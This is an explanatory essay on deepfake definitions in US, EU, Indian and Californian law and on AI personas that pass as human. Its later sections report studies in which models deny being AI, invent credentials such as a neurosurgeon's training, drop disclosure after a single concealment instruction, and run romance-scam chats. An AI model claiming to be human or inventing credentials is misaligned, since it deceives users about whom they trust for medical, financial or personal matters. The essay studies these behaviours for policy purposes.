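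"Indistinguishable" is also a strict standard if read literally. In the DF26 experiment, only one generator's clips met it. Viewers caught most of Grok Imagine's fakes, so a defendant could argue that fakes of that quality are distinguishable. Judges may well apply a looser standard, such as whether most people would take the picture for a photograph at a normal glance.

A separate part of the Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Enacts Take It Down Act* (2025), and platforms had a year to set up the process. The removal requirement covers any "intimate visual depiction" published without consent and doesn't use the word "indistinguishable". A digital forgery is an intimate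 visual depiction that is also indistinguishable from a real one, so the broader term seems to include fakes that are easy to spot. If so, a platform may have to remove a clumsy face swap even though posting it wasn't a crime under the Act.

### The EU's definition of a deep fake

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles existing people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial. Companies that provide image, video, audio or text generators have a separate duty to put a machine-readable mark in the output, whether or not it looks real. This second duty has exceptions, such as for routine editing tools.

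The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as "a person". American courts protect satire by assuming a reader who is no dullard, but the Commission rejects the average viewer as the standard. Makers should consider everyone who can be expected to see their content, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. It may be enough that the content would fool those viewers. A broad test makes more sense here than in libel law, because the maker usually just has to add a label.

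Under the guidelines, photorealism makes something more likely to be a deep fake but isn't decisive. The maker must also consider the message, the setting and what the audience expects. Something can be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive. The guidelines also stretch the definition by extending "existing" to people and things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deep fake, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could read "existing" more narrowly.

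These duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force a week earlier, on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the delay didn't apply to deepfake labels or chatbot notices, so all of these duties now apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

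The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts, describes what a label should look like. Signatories use an icon built around the letters "AI", normally placed inside the picture. In a video, the icon appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly because people share clips and screenshots. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed (European Commission, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the part on machine-readable marks, but none is listed as signing the part on visible labels.

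An AI label also gives people less information than the satirist's caption does. According to the code, its labels show that content is artificial but don't indicate whether people should trust it, so an honest reconstruction of a car crash would carry the same icon as a fabricated scene of a bribe.

### The lighter rule for art and satire

If a deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", its maker still has to disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the code, the icon can go beside the video or in the opening credits. California's AB 2839 was much stricter, requiring a notice on screen throughout the video.

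According to the guidelines, the word "evidently" excludes from the rule anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. They suggest considering whether the content uses irony or exaggeration, whether the platform is known for satire, and what viewers expect. If a video both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

Under this compromise, a label beside the frame is as easy to lose as the satirist's caption, so the lighter rule does little for people who see only a stranger's copy. Under the guidelines, makers aren't expected to plan for third parties spreading a fake beyond its foreseeable audience, and someone who only reposts it has no duty under Article 50, because they didn't use the AI system. The guidelines only encourage platforms, and professionals who pass content on, to keep its audience informed.

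They also exempt people who make deep fakes in a purely personal capacity, even if they share them on social media. A satirist who earns regular income from a social media page would have to label a deep fake video, while a hobbyist who posts the same video to as many followers might not.

### India and California

India's amended rules for online platforms, in force since 20 February 2026, cover "synthetically generated information", defined as artificial or altered audio or visual material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Services that let people make such material must label it prominently and embed information about its origin, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare it. Here too, a label doesn't make unlawful content lawful. India's definition combines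 the American word "indistinguishable" with a test closer to the EU's idea of a false appearance.

California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, applies the same idea to conversation. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not anyone would be misled.

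The EU, by contrast, requires chatbot providers to make sure users are told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The two rules differ when a reasonable user would be unsure. EU law requires a notice because the answer isn't obvious, but California's law may not, because an unsure user hasn't been misled into believing anything. The EU rule is better for users because it informs them before they form a mistaken belief.

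### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would give everyone in the United States a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. As introduced in May, it defined a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. The definition covered performances the person never gave and real ones that somebody had materially altered. Anyone who published an unauthorised replica would be liable if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was unauthorised.

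The bill applies only to replicas that look or sound real, but they don't have to deceive anyone, and a label is generally no defence. This is close to the view in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that people should have authority over the use of their image. Deception matters mainly for documentaries and biographical works, which are excluded unless the replica gives the false impression that the person really took part. A label could help prevent that impression. The bill also excludes news reporting, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

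The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June and replaced its original text (Donaldson, 2026). Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies support it (S&P Global, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, to pass a bill letting people sue over deepfakes. That bill, as described in Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), closely resembles this one.

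The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill as written. Mullin (2026) argues in the EFF's *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that critics warned of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a video can get it removed by complaining. NetChoice's Amy Bos said platforms would have a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much.

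The May text shows how that could happen. A platform that receives a valid complaint can avoid liability by removing the video as soon as feasible. Sites built around users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match its *digital fingerprint*, a code computed from the file. Suppose the mayor complains about the stranger's "leaked" copy and the platform removes it. If the satirist then reposts the original with its caption, the fingerprint will match because the caption isn't part of the file. The platform would have to remove a lawful joke or give up its protection from liability.

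Supporters stress what people can't do without such a right. Senator Marsha Blackburn said in her office's statement, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), that AI shouldn't give scammers and predators a "free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses. The exclusions for satire and news partly answer the EFF, and Ground News reports that senators signalled further changes to address free speech concerns. But an exclusion that a satirist can prove in court is of limited use if the platform has already removed the video. The critics are right about that weakness, but it comes from the removal procedure and would remain if Congress dropped "highly realistic" from the definition.

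### The mayor's clip under two definitions

| Law | What the fake must be like | Who must be fooled | Does a label change liability? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | "Indistinguishable" from an authentic depiction | A reasonable person must be unable to tell, but needn't believe it | A caption probably doesn't | In force |
| EU AI Act | Falsely appears authentic or truthful | Possibly only the most easily fooled part of the expected audience | Yes, labelling is the duty | In force |
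| India's rules | Appears real, and likely to seem "indistinguishable" | Unspecified viewers | Yes, but unlawful content stays unlawful | In force |
| California SB 243 | Seems human in conversation | A reasonable person | Yes, notice is the duty | In force |
| NO FAKES Act, as introduced | "Highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" | Nobody | Generally no | Bill |

The mayor's confession is a test case for both the EU and NO FAKES definitions. Suppose the satirist earns a living from the page and posts all four versions there.

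| Version | EU AI Act | NO FAKES Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Felt puppet | Not covered, since no AI was used | Not covered, since it isn't computer-generated |
| Impressionist | Not covered, for the same reason | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Flickering face swap | Probably a deep fake if some expected viewers would miss the flicker | Clearly recognisable, but perhaps not "highly realistic" |
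| Flawless video | Probably a deep fake that needs an AI label | A replica, lawful only if the satire exclusion applies |

The satirist could argue that even the flawless video isn't a deep fake under the EU definition, because nobody visiting a well-known satire page expects a genuine confession. The guidelines allow this kind of argument, but it is risky if people who don't know the page are likely to see the video. The caption can't take the video outside the definition, because the duty to label a deep fake would then disappear as soon as somebody complied.

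The satirist's caption may not satisfy the duty, because it identifies the video as a joke without mentioning AI. The satirist would also have to persuade a regulator that the work is *evidently* satirical to qualify for the lighter rule. A believable confession to taking a bribe contains little irony or exaggeration, so the argument would depend almost entirely on the page's reputation.

The EU's Article 50 doesn't apply to the stranger who reposts the flawless video as "leaked", because the stranger didn't make it. The rule therefore misses the person who does most of the deceiving and applies mainly to someone who was trying to be honest. The NO FAKES Act, an American bill, would make the stranger liable if they knew the video was an unauthorised replica, and they could hardly claim to be publishing satire. A stranger who sincerely believed it was real would not be liable, at least until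 they learned the truth and failed to take it down.

### Crude fakes that escape

If a man pastes a colleague's face onto a pornographic photograph and leaves an obvious join at the neck, the picture may humiliate her as badly as a more realistic fake would. But the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover the picture if any reasonable person would see that it is fake, which could give him a reason to leave the join visible.

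Without the restriction, the crime might extend to cruel drawings and cartoons, and the exception for matters of public concern would protect only some of them. But Congress could have avoided criminalising caricatures and still covered clumsy face swaps, either by excluding drawings directly or by requiring only that the picture use a recognisable photographic likeness.

Definitions based on AI also exclude *cheap fakes*, such as the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, so Article 50 doesn't require anyone to label them. The guidelines note that the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It lists prominent markings among the measures very large platforms may use against misleading media, whatever technology produced it.

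### Harmless fakes that get caught

The guidelines' examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. A film with a digitally de-aged actor also counts, though under the lighter rule. Leaving either unlabelled would harm few people, but a small icon or a line in the credits is easy to add, so it is reasonable for the EU to apply the labelling requirement broadly.

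The same breadth matters more when the consequence is a lawsuit. If a fan posted a realistic, clearly labelled video of a famous singer performing "Happy Birthday" for a friend, it would deceive nobody and wouldn't be satire, news or commentary, yet it would be an unauthorised replica under the May version of the NO FAKES Act. Ground News puts the maximum penalty at $750,000. People who think everyone should control their own likeness will welcome this result, but on their view it's unclear why a slightly less realistic video should be free of liability.

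### When nearly everything looks real

A realism test is useful only while it separates some fakes from others. As generators improve, most synthetic photographs and videos of ordinary scenes will pass it, and it will exclude little except cartoons and clearly impossible scenes. Whether a law covers a particular fake will then depend mainly on the law's other conditions. That would improve the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because it would become in practice a law about consent and harm.

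Labelling laws face a new difficulty when most deceivers ignore them. Suppose companies and individuals publish 1,000 realistic AI videos, of which 950 are harmless and 50 are meant to deceive. The makers of the harmless videos label all of them, while the deceivers label only 5. Only about 0.5% of the labelled videos (5 out of 955) are then deceptive, and the other 45 deceptive videos look like ordinary footage. The labels are accurate, but people who get used to them may learn to ignore them, or to assume that anything without one is real.

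Growing scepticism could weaken the EU's definition, as it could Hawaii's, but this would happen more slowly because the EU takes vulnerable viewers into account. Scepticism would not affect the word "indistinguishable", since someone who believes neither of two videos may still be unable to tell which is real.

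## AI personas that pass as human

People can ask a chatbot whether it is human. If the model reliably answers truthfully, they can learn that it is an AI, and nobody can crop out that disclosure as they can a video's caption. The added problem is that a chatbot, unlike a video, can adapt to the person it may be fooling.

Suppose a town hall uses a language model to answer questions in its website's chat window and instructs it to be Sam, a cheerful clerk who has worked there for twenty years. Sam is a *persona*, meaning a name, character or role that someone has instructed an AI system to present. Sam is invented, so the town hall hasn't used anybody's likeness. But a resident who mistakes Sam for a person may trust Sam's advice about a planning dispute because of those supposed twenty years of experience.

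### What a persona can imitate

Sam seems to be human, to have professional experience and to have feelings. The philosopher John Danaher's account of robots helps to judge these separately. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, classifies deception by what it is about:

- *External state deception* misrepresents the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
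- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while filming them with a hidden camera.

Danaher says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further purpose, either the robot's or someone else's. The definition can apply to a chatbot even if chatbots have no intentions. A claim to be human fits two of the categories. It suggests a body and a life that the model lacks, and it conceals that Sam is software, perhaps holding a thousand other conversations at the same time.

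Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal. He thinks superficial state deception usually isn't deception. People can't inspect their partners' feelings, so they have to judge them by behaviour. If consistent behaviour is good enough evidence of love in a human, he argues, it should be good enough in a robot, whether or not the robot has a brain. A robot that acts affectionately on some days and against its user's interests on others may be a false friend, but the evidence for this is its inconsistent behaviour.

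Musiał (2023) objects in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* that Danaher's approach can't determine in any particular case whether a robot is feigning a state. If behaviour is the only test, a more convincing imitation of a state always counts as stronger evidence that the robot has it.

Danaher's argument is also much weaker for credentials than for feelings. Behaviour may be the best available evidence of affection, but medical schools keep records of their graduates, and sounding like a surgeon does not give someone a degree. Likewise, there is better evidence of whether Sam is human than how Sam talks, and talking like a person does not make Sam one. A resident who asks whether Sam is a person wants to know what is at the other end of the chat, not how kindly to treat it.

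Ordinary people seem to agree with Danaher only in part. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday rental. In the third, a shop robot carrying a couch complains of feeling sore and underpaid, although it can't feel anything.

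People judged the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least, as Danaher would expect. They found the lie about the husband and the feigned soreness roughly equally deceptive, but generally approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness. They may have been judging the motives and consequences, though, because the stories differ in more than the type of deception. The lie spares someone grief, while the feigned soreness leads a worried colleague to find somebody else to carry the couch.

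### Role play without a true voice

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that chatbots are best understood as role-playing "all the way down". On this account, the model is playing a character when it answers as Sam, but the helpful assistant most people talk to is also a character. Removing the Sam persona therefore wouldn't uncover an agent with a true voice of its own.

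On Shanahan and colleagues' account, a chatbot can produce a falsehood in several ways. It can make something up. It can play a truthful character but give outdated information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as the world champions. Or it can play a deceptive character, in which case it makes sense to say that the character lies deliberately. They add that someone could expose such a character by asking the same question in different contexts, because an effective deceiver has to adjust its story to what each listener knows.

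*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes in a footnote that describing the behaviour as role play lets people talk about models in human terms fairly safely. A resident can say that Sam lied without first settling whether a language model has beliefs.

But a model can be playing a role when the user isn't, just as the improvisers in the subway car were playing roles and the other riders weren't. When Sam claims to be human, the model stays in character, but the resident comes to believe something false, which is deception in the broad sense.

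Deception in the strict sense requires an intention, and the town hall is the most likely to have had one, since it wrote the biography. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a machine's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character who wrote another man's love letters.

### The Turing test, with and without a persona

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In the three-party version of the *Turing test*, a judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the human, which is the conversational equivalent of reaching the realism threshold.

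In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a paid research platform, and each game lasted up to five minutes. Some models received background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a replication with 205 people and 15-minute games.

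| Machine | Time limit | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
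| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success. When a judge has to choose between two conversations, sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices).

Judges correctly chose the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona, a d′ of about 0.5. With the persona, they were right in only 27%, a d′ of about −0.9, which is further below zero than the d′ for ChatGPT's synthetic faces.

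Both sets of instructions told the model to pass as human, so the persona changed only the model's manner. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players, who had no coaching, might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

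Conversational style mattered because judges paid most attention to it. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, though people who think of doing this may be better judges anyway.

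The 15-minute games show that extra time doesn't necessarily help. Because Jones and Bergen gave both language models the persona, we can't tell from these games whether GPT-5 needed it.

An experiment in Finland in May 2026 suggests that a newer model can work out for itself how to pass as human. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the instructions for playing the human. They added only one instruction, to match the length of the human's answers. They expected the model to fail because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. In the final verdicts, 17 of 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

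Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. One cited a missing comma and colloquial word forms as signs of a human. Judges did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models. The model passed because the judges' success rate didn't differ significantly from chance, which is an easy standard to meet in a small study. The 36 verdicts are also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

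### Imitating one person, and fooling people who aren't looking

Passing as human is easier than passing as a particular person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that tests of whether an AI can pass as human use short text chats with strangers, and that playing a fictional character isn't the same as copying a real personality.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two anonymous partners about an imaginary emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which partner was the researcher.

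When choosing between the researcher and the system, the friends picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When choosing between the system and a friend who was also imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, but there were too few rounds to conclude that friends can't tell the difference. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as one about last year's birthday present, which a suspicious friend would probably ask first outside an experiment.

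In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would spend a week messaging two people. One partner was a human operator, and the other was a language model set up to text like a person. Unlike judges in a Turing test, the participants had no reason to suspect that either partner was a machine. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with it, compared with 18% for the human operators.

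The sample is small, and a skilled fraudster might do better than the operators in the study. The researchers studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending people before persuading them to make fake investments. Their interviews with 145 insiders suggest that 87% of the workers in these operations do the messaging that comes before the theft. The three content filters they tested flagged none of the conversations, probably because befriending someone looks harmless.

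### How people ask, and what models answer

A resident who suspects that Sam is a chatbot could ask, which would be simpler than analysing Sam's slang. *Identity disclosure* is an AI system's explicit statement that it is an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how people ask and whether models disclose that they are AI.

In a survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then showed 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios and collected 3,152 written or spoken questions and replies in five languages. Only 31% asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Another 18% asked something personal, such as whether the other party was married, and 11% requested something they thought an AI couldn't do, such as a video call.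 In 37% of cases, people didn't explicitly probe. They asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

The researchers next gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, without any instructions about disclosure. They asked the models only the direct questions.

| Model | Clear disclosure when asked directly |
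|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 52% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13% |
| Lowest of the 17 | 8% |

All of Google's models had among the lowest rates of disclosing that they were AI. The rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. These figures count only clear statements that the speaker is an AI, so a rate of 8% doesn't mean the model claimed to be human the rest of the time. Some of the other answers were evasive.

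The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% for text). Even though nobody had told them to hide anything, models disclosed that they were AI less often in scam scenarios, where users most need a truthful answer, than in customer service.

Indirect questions limit how much even a truthful model can help. If 31% of people ask directly and the model discloses 92% of the time, about 28% of all attempts get a clear answer through a direct question. For GPT-4o the figure would be 4%. These estimates are somewhat low, because an indirect question may also lead a model to disclose, and people can ask again if they are still unsure.

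The researchers also tested how often the three best models for text and for speech disclosed that they were AIs under different prompts. The models did so in 75–91% of cases with no role and 52–78% with a role. A single sentence telling them to hide this lowered the rates to 3–27%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90% to under 5%. A business that wants customers to think Sam is human therefore needs no technical skill to stop the model from disclosing in most cases.

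Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 shows that a company's older models are a poor guide to how its later ones behave.

### The neurosurgeon with no medical degree

Giving a model a professional role can lead it to invent credentials and conceal that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 models whose weights anyone can download, from companies including Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and OpenAI. Diep assigned each model a profession and asked it four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge.

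The models acknowledged being AIs in nearly every answer when they had no persona or were told to be an AI assistant, but in only 36% of answers when they were given professional personas. The rate also varied widely by profession. On the opening question, the models acknowledged being AIs in 35.4% of answers as financial advisers and 3.8% as neurosurgeons. Over all four questions, the rates were 60.1% and 24.0%. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

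These figures aren't comparable with those in RealityTest, because Diep never asked the models whether they were AIs. The neurosurgeon's instructions included 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser's included hundreds of clients, so the difference may come from the wording and not the profession. But patients are probably more likely to ask surgeons about their experience than whether they are human, and the answer affects how much patients trust the advice.

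In a separate experiment, Diep changed the instructions for the neurosurgeon persona. With the original wording, the model disclosed that it was an AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%.

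Shanahan's account suggests a reason for this pattern, though Diep's experiment can't confirm it. A model playing a neurosurgeon can follow a general instruction to be honest without leaving the character, because an honest neurosurgeon asked about training would describe medical school. An instruction about the model's "true nature" refers to something outside the character. Explicit permission raised disclosure by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but the rate fell in at least one. Larger models didn't reliably disclose more than smaller ones.

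### Playing a role without denying being an AI

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system may play a role, but must say that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks whether it is an AI or whether it is human. This rule is narrower than a ban on personas, which would also prohibit many harmless uses, such as tutors with names and characters in games.

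The rule distinguishes identity from role. A chatbot can truthfully play a maths tutor or a girlfriend, so it may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" It must not answer yes to "Are you a human?" because it can't be both an AI and a human. Gausen and colleagues also treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about the role. That seems right for a user who knows the character is artificial. But a lonely man who thinks he has met someone online may ask the same question to find out whether she is real, and a simple yes would strengthen his mistake.

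Gausen and colleagues want companies to build AI disclosure into the model itself, because a business can leave a notice out of the chat window and users may stop noticing one that is there. In their tests, disclosure rates were often high for ordinary assistants, but they dropped substantially in role play and fell almost to zero when instructions told the model to conceal that it was an AI.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a similar rule. Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Role play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant was not supposed to pretend to be human or to have feelings, though it could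 still reply naturally to "How are you?"

The word "sincerely" is the main difference between Anthropic's rule and the one in *Disclosure by Design*. If a user is writing a detective story with Claude, and the detective asks a suspect whether he is human, an announcement that Claude is an AI would spoil the scene without informing anybody. But an exception for insincere questions requires the model to infer what the user means. When that is unclear, the model should disclose that it is an AI, because interrupting a story does much less harm than leaving someone with a false belief about who is giving medical advice or asking for money.

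Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that a written rule isn't enough. Under Anthropic's rule, a business shouldn't be able to make Claude deny being an AI, yet one sentence reduced disclosure to under 5%. Some of the answers that didn't disclose may have been evasions, which the rule doesn't clearly forbid, but a resident who sincerely asks Sam and gets an evasive answer still doesn't know what Sam is. The model may also have taken some of the test conversations for fiction.

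### Companions whose users know the facts

People who use companion apps generally know that the friend or partner they have chosen to talk to is artificial. If they do, the signal claim implies that the persona will do little harm, however human it seems. Danaher goes further, arguing that a robot can be a genuine friend if it behaves like one completely and consistently.

People who know they are dealing with a machine can still empathise with it, care for it or hesitate to hurt it. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this *partial deception*. The paper compares it to the willing suspension of disbelief, but argues that it isn't always willing, because people are often unaware of how the machine affects them.

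"Deception" may be the wrong word for emotional attachment to a chatbot. Someone can miss a chatbot without having false beliefs about it, just as someone can cry at a film without having false beliefs about the actors. It becomes deception if the user starts to believe that the chatbot misses them too, assuming that it doesn't. Users can also become less aware that they are talking to an AI over a long relationship. RealityTest includes this among the situations that make people unsure what they are talking to, although only 7 of its 356 reports involved companions or therapy.

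The Cyrano question matters here even when the user has no false beliefs. A companion that expresses sadness whenever its user logs off may serve a company that earns more from longer conversations. The user knows that the companion is an AI but may not know why it expresses sadness. Danaher's hidden state deception covers this case if the display of sadness conceals an aim of keeping people online. Disclosing that the companion is an AI wouldn't reveal that aim.

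### Seeming conscious

An AI companion that talks about its feelings may persuade people that it has them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2023 that AI systems shouldn't confuse users about whether they are sentient or deserve moral consideration. He worries that people might make real sacrifices for a system that feels nothing, or mistreat one that has feelings because it looks like an ordinary tool. He therefore wants companies to design systems that prompt emotional reactions suited to what the systems really are.

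In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, focused on the first mistake. He warned that companies would soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He expected many people to believe that such AI was conscious and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, and he urged companies not to build AI systems that seem like people.

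Danaher's view leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because he takes complete and consistent behaviour as good evidence of an inner state. The likelihood ratio used earlier for videos helps show why this goes wrong for chatbots. Unlike a whimpering dog, a language model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings such as love and loneliness, and a persona may instruct it to be affectionate. It would probably produce the same words with or without feelings, so the ratio is close to one and the words are very weak evidence of feelings.

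That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the system feels nothing. It also complicates Schwitzgebel's proposal, because a company can't match a system's appearance to its moral status without knowing that status. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the assistant to acknowledge, if a user pressed the question, that AI consciousness is a matter of debate, without taking a side. Suleyman would presumably find this too open, but a flat denial of feelings would go beyond what anyone has established. A model can still state as fact that it is an AI, whatever the truth about consciousness.

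One response to these worries is to keep reminding people that they are talking to an AI. California's companion-chatbot law, for example, requires regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Someone who knowingly confides in a chatbot learns nothing from hearing again that it isn't human. If that person is isolated, the reminder may make them feel even more alone, and it could come when they are in acute distress.

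This is a good argument against reminders on a fixed timer, but not against answering truthfully when somebody asks. Answering on request lets users choose whether to be told, though it won't help those who have stopped wondering. A companion could also say that it is an AI when a user seems to be acting on the belief that it is human, for instance by buying a train ticket to meet it.

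## How models and media can signal that they are artificial

A companion chatbot can tell users that it is artificial when they ask, but a video's maker has to put a signal in the picture, beside it or inside the file. The signal works only if everyone who passes the video on leaves it there and the audience can read it. Viewers can read a caption unaided, but they need the right software to detect a hidden watermark.

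### Labels and spoken notices

OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google's Veo both put a visible mark on their videos, according to The Star (2025). Viewers need no tools to see it, but the word "Sora" means little to someone who has never heard of the product. The mark is also easy to remove. A journalist at the online publication Indicator cropped Sora's mark out of a fake video of a fire, even though the mark moves around the picture, and posted the video on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. None of the three platforms labelled it.

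On a phone call there may be no screen, so the caller depends on what the voice says. A business can open the call with a notice such as "You are speaking with an automated system". Gausen and colleagues point out that such notices are technically simple but hard to enforce, because each business using a model has to add its own. A caller may also miss the opening, as late listeners to *The War of the Worlds* did.

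### Exaggeration and style

A creator can also make the imitation itself look or sound artificial, as the satirist does with the felt puppet. This signal works in any language and remains when the media is copied. A deceiver could use a video generator to turn the puppet into a realistic mayor, but making a new fake would be simpler.

An exaggerated script is a less reliable signal than a puppet's visible felt because, by Poe's law, some people will take any extreme statement seriously. An artificial style also doesn't stop people from responding socially. Gausen and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were polite to computers with crude synthetic voices and applied gender stereotypes to them. A robotic voice can therefore keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, but they may still become attached to it.

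### Signed records of where a file came from

C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for recording a file's origin. A camera, an editing program or an AI model attaches a note to the file, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the note and whether the file has changed since.

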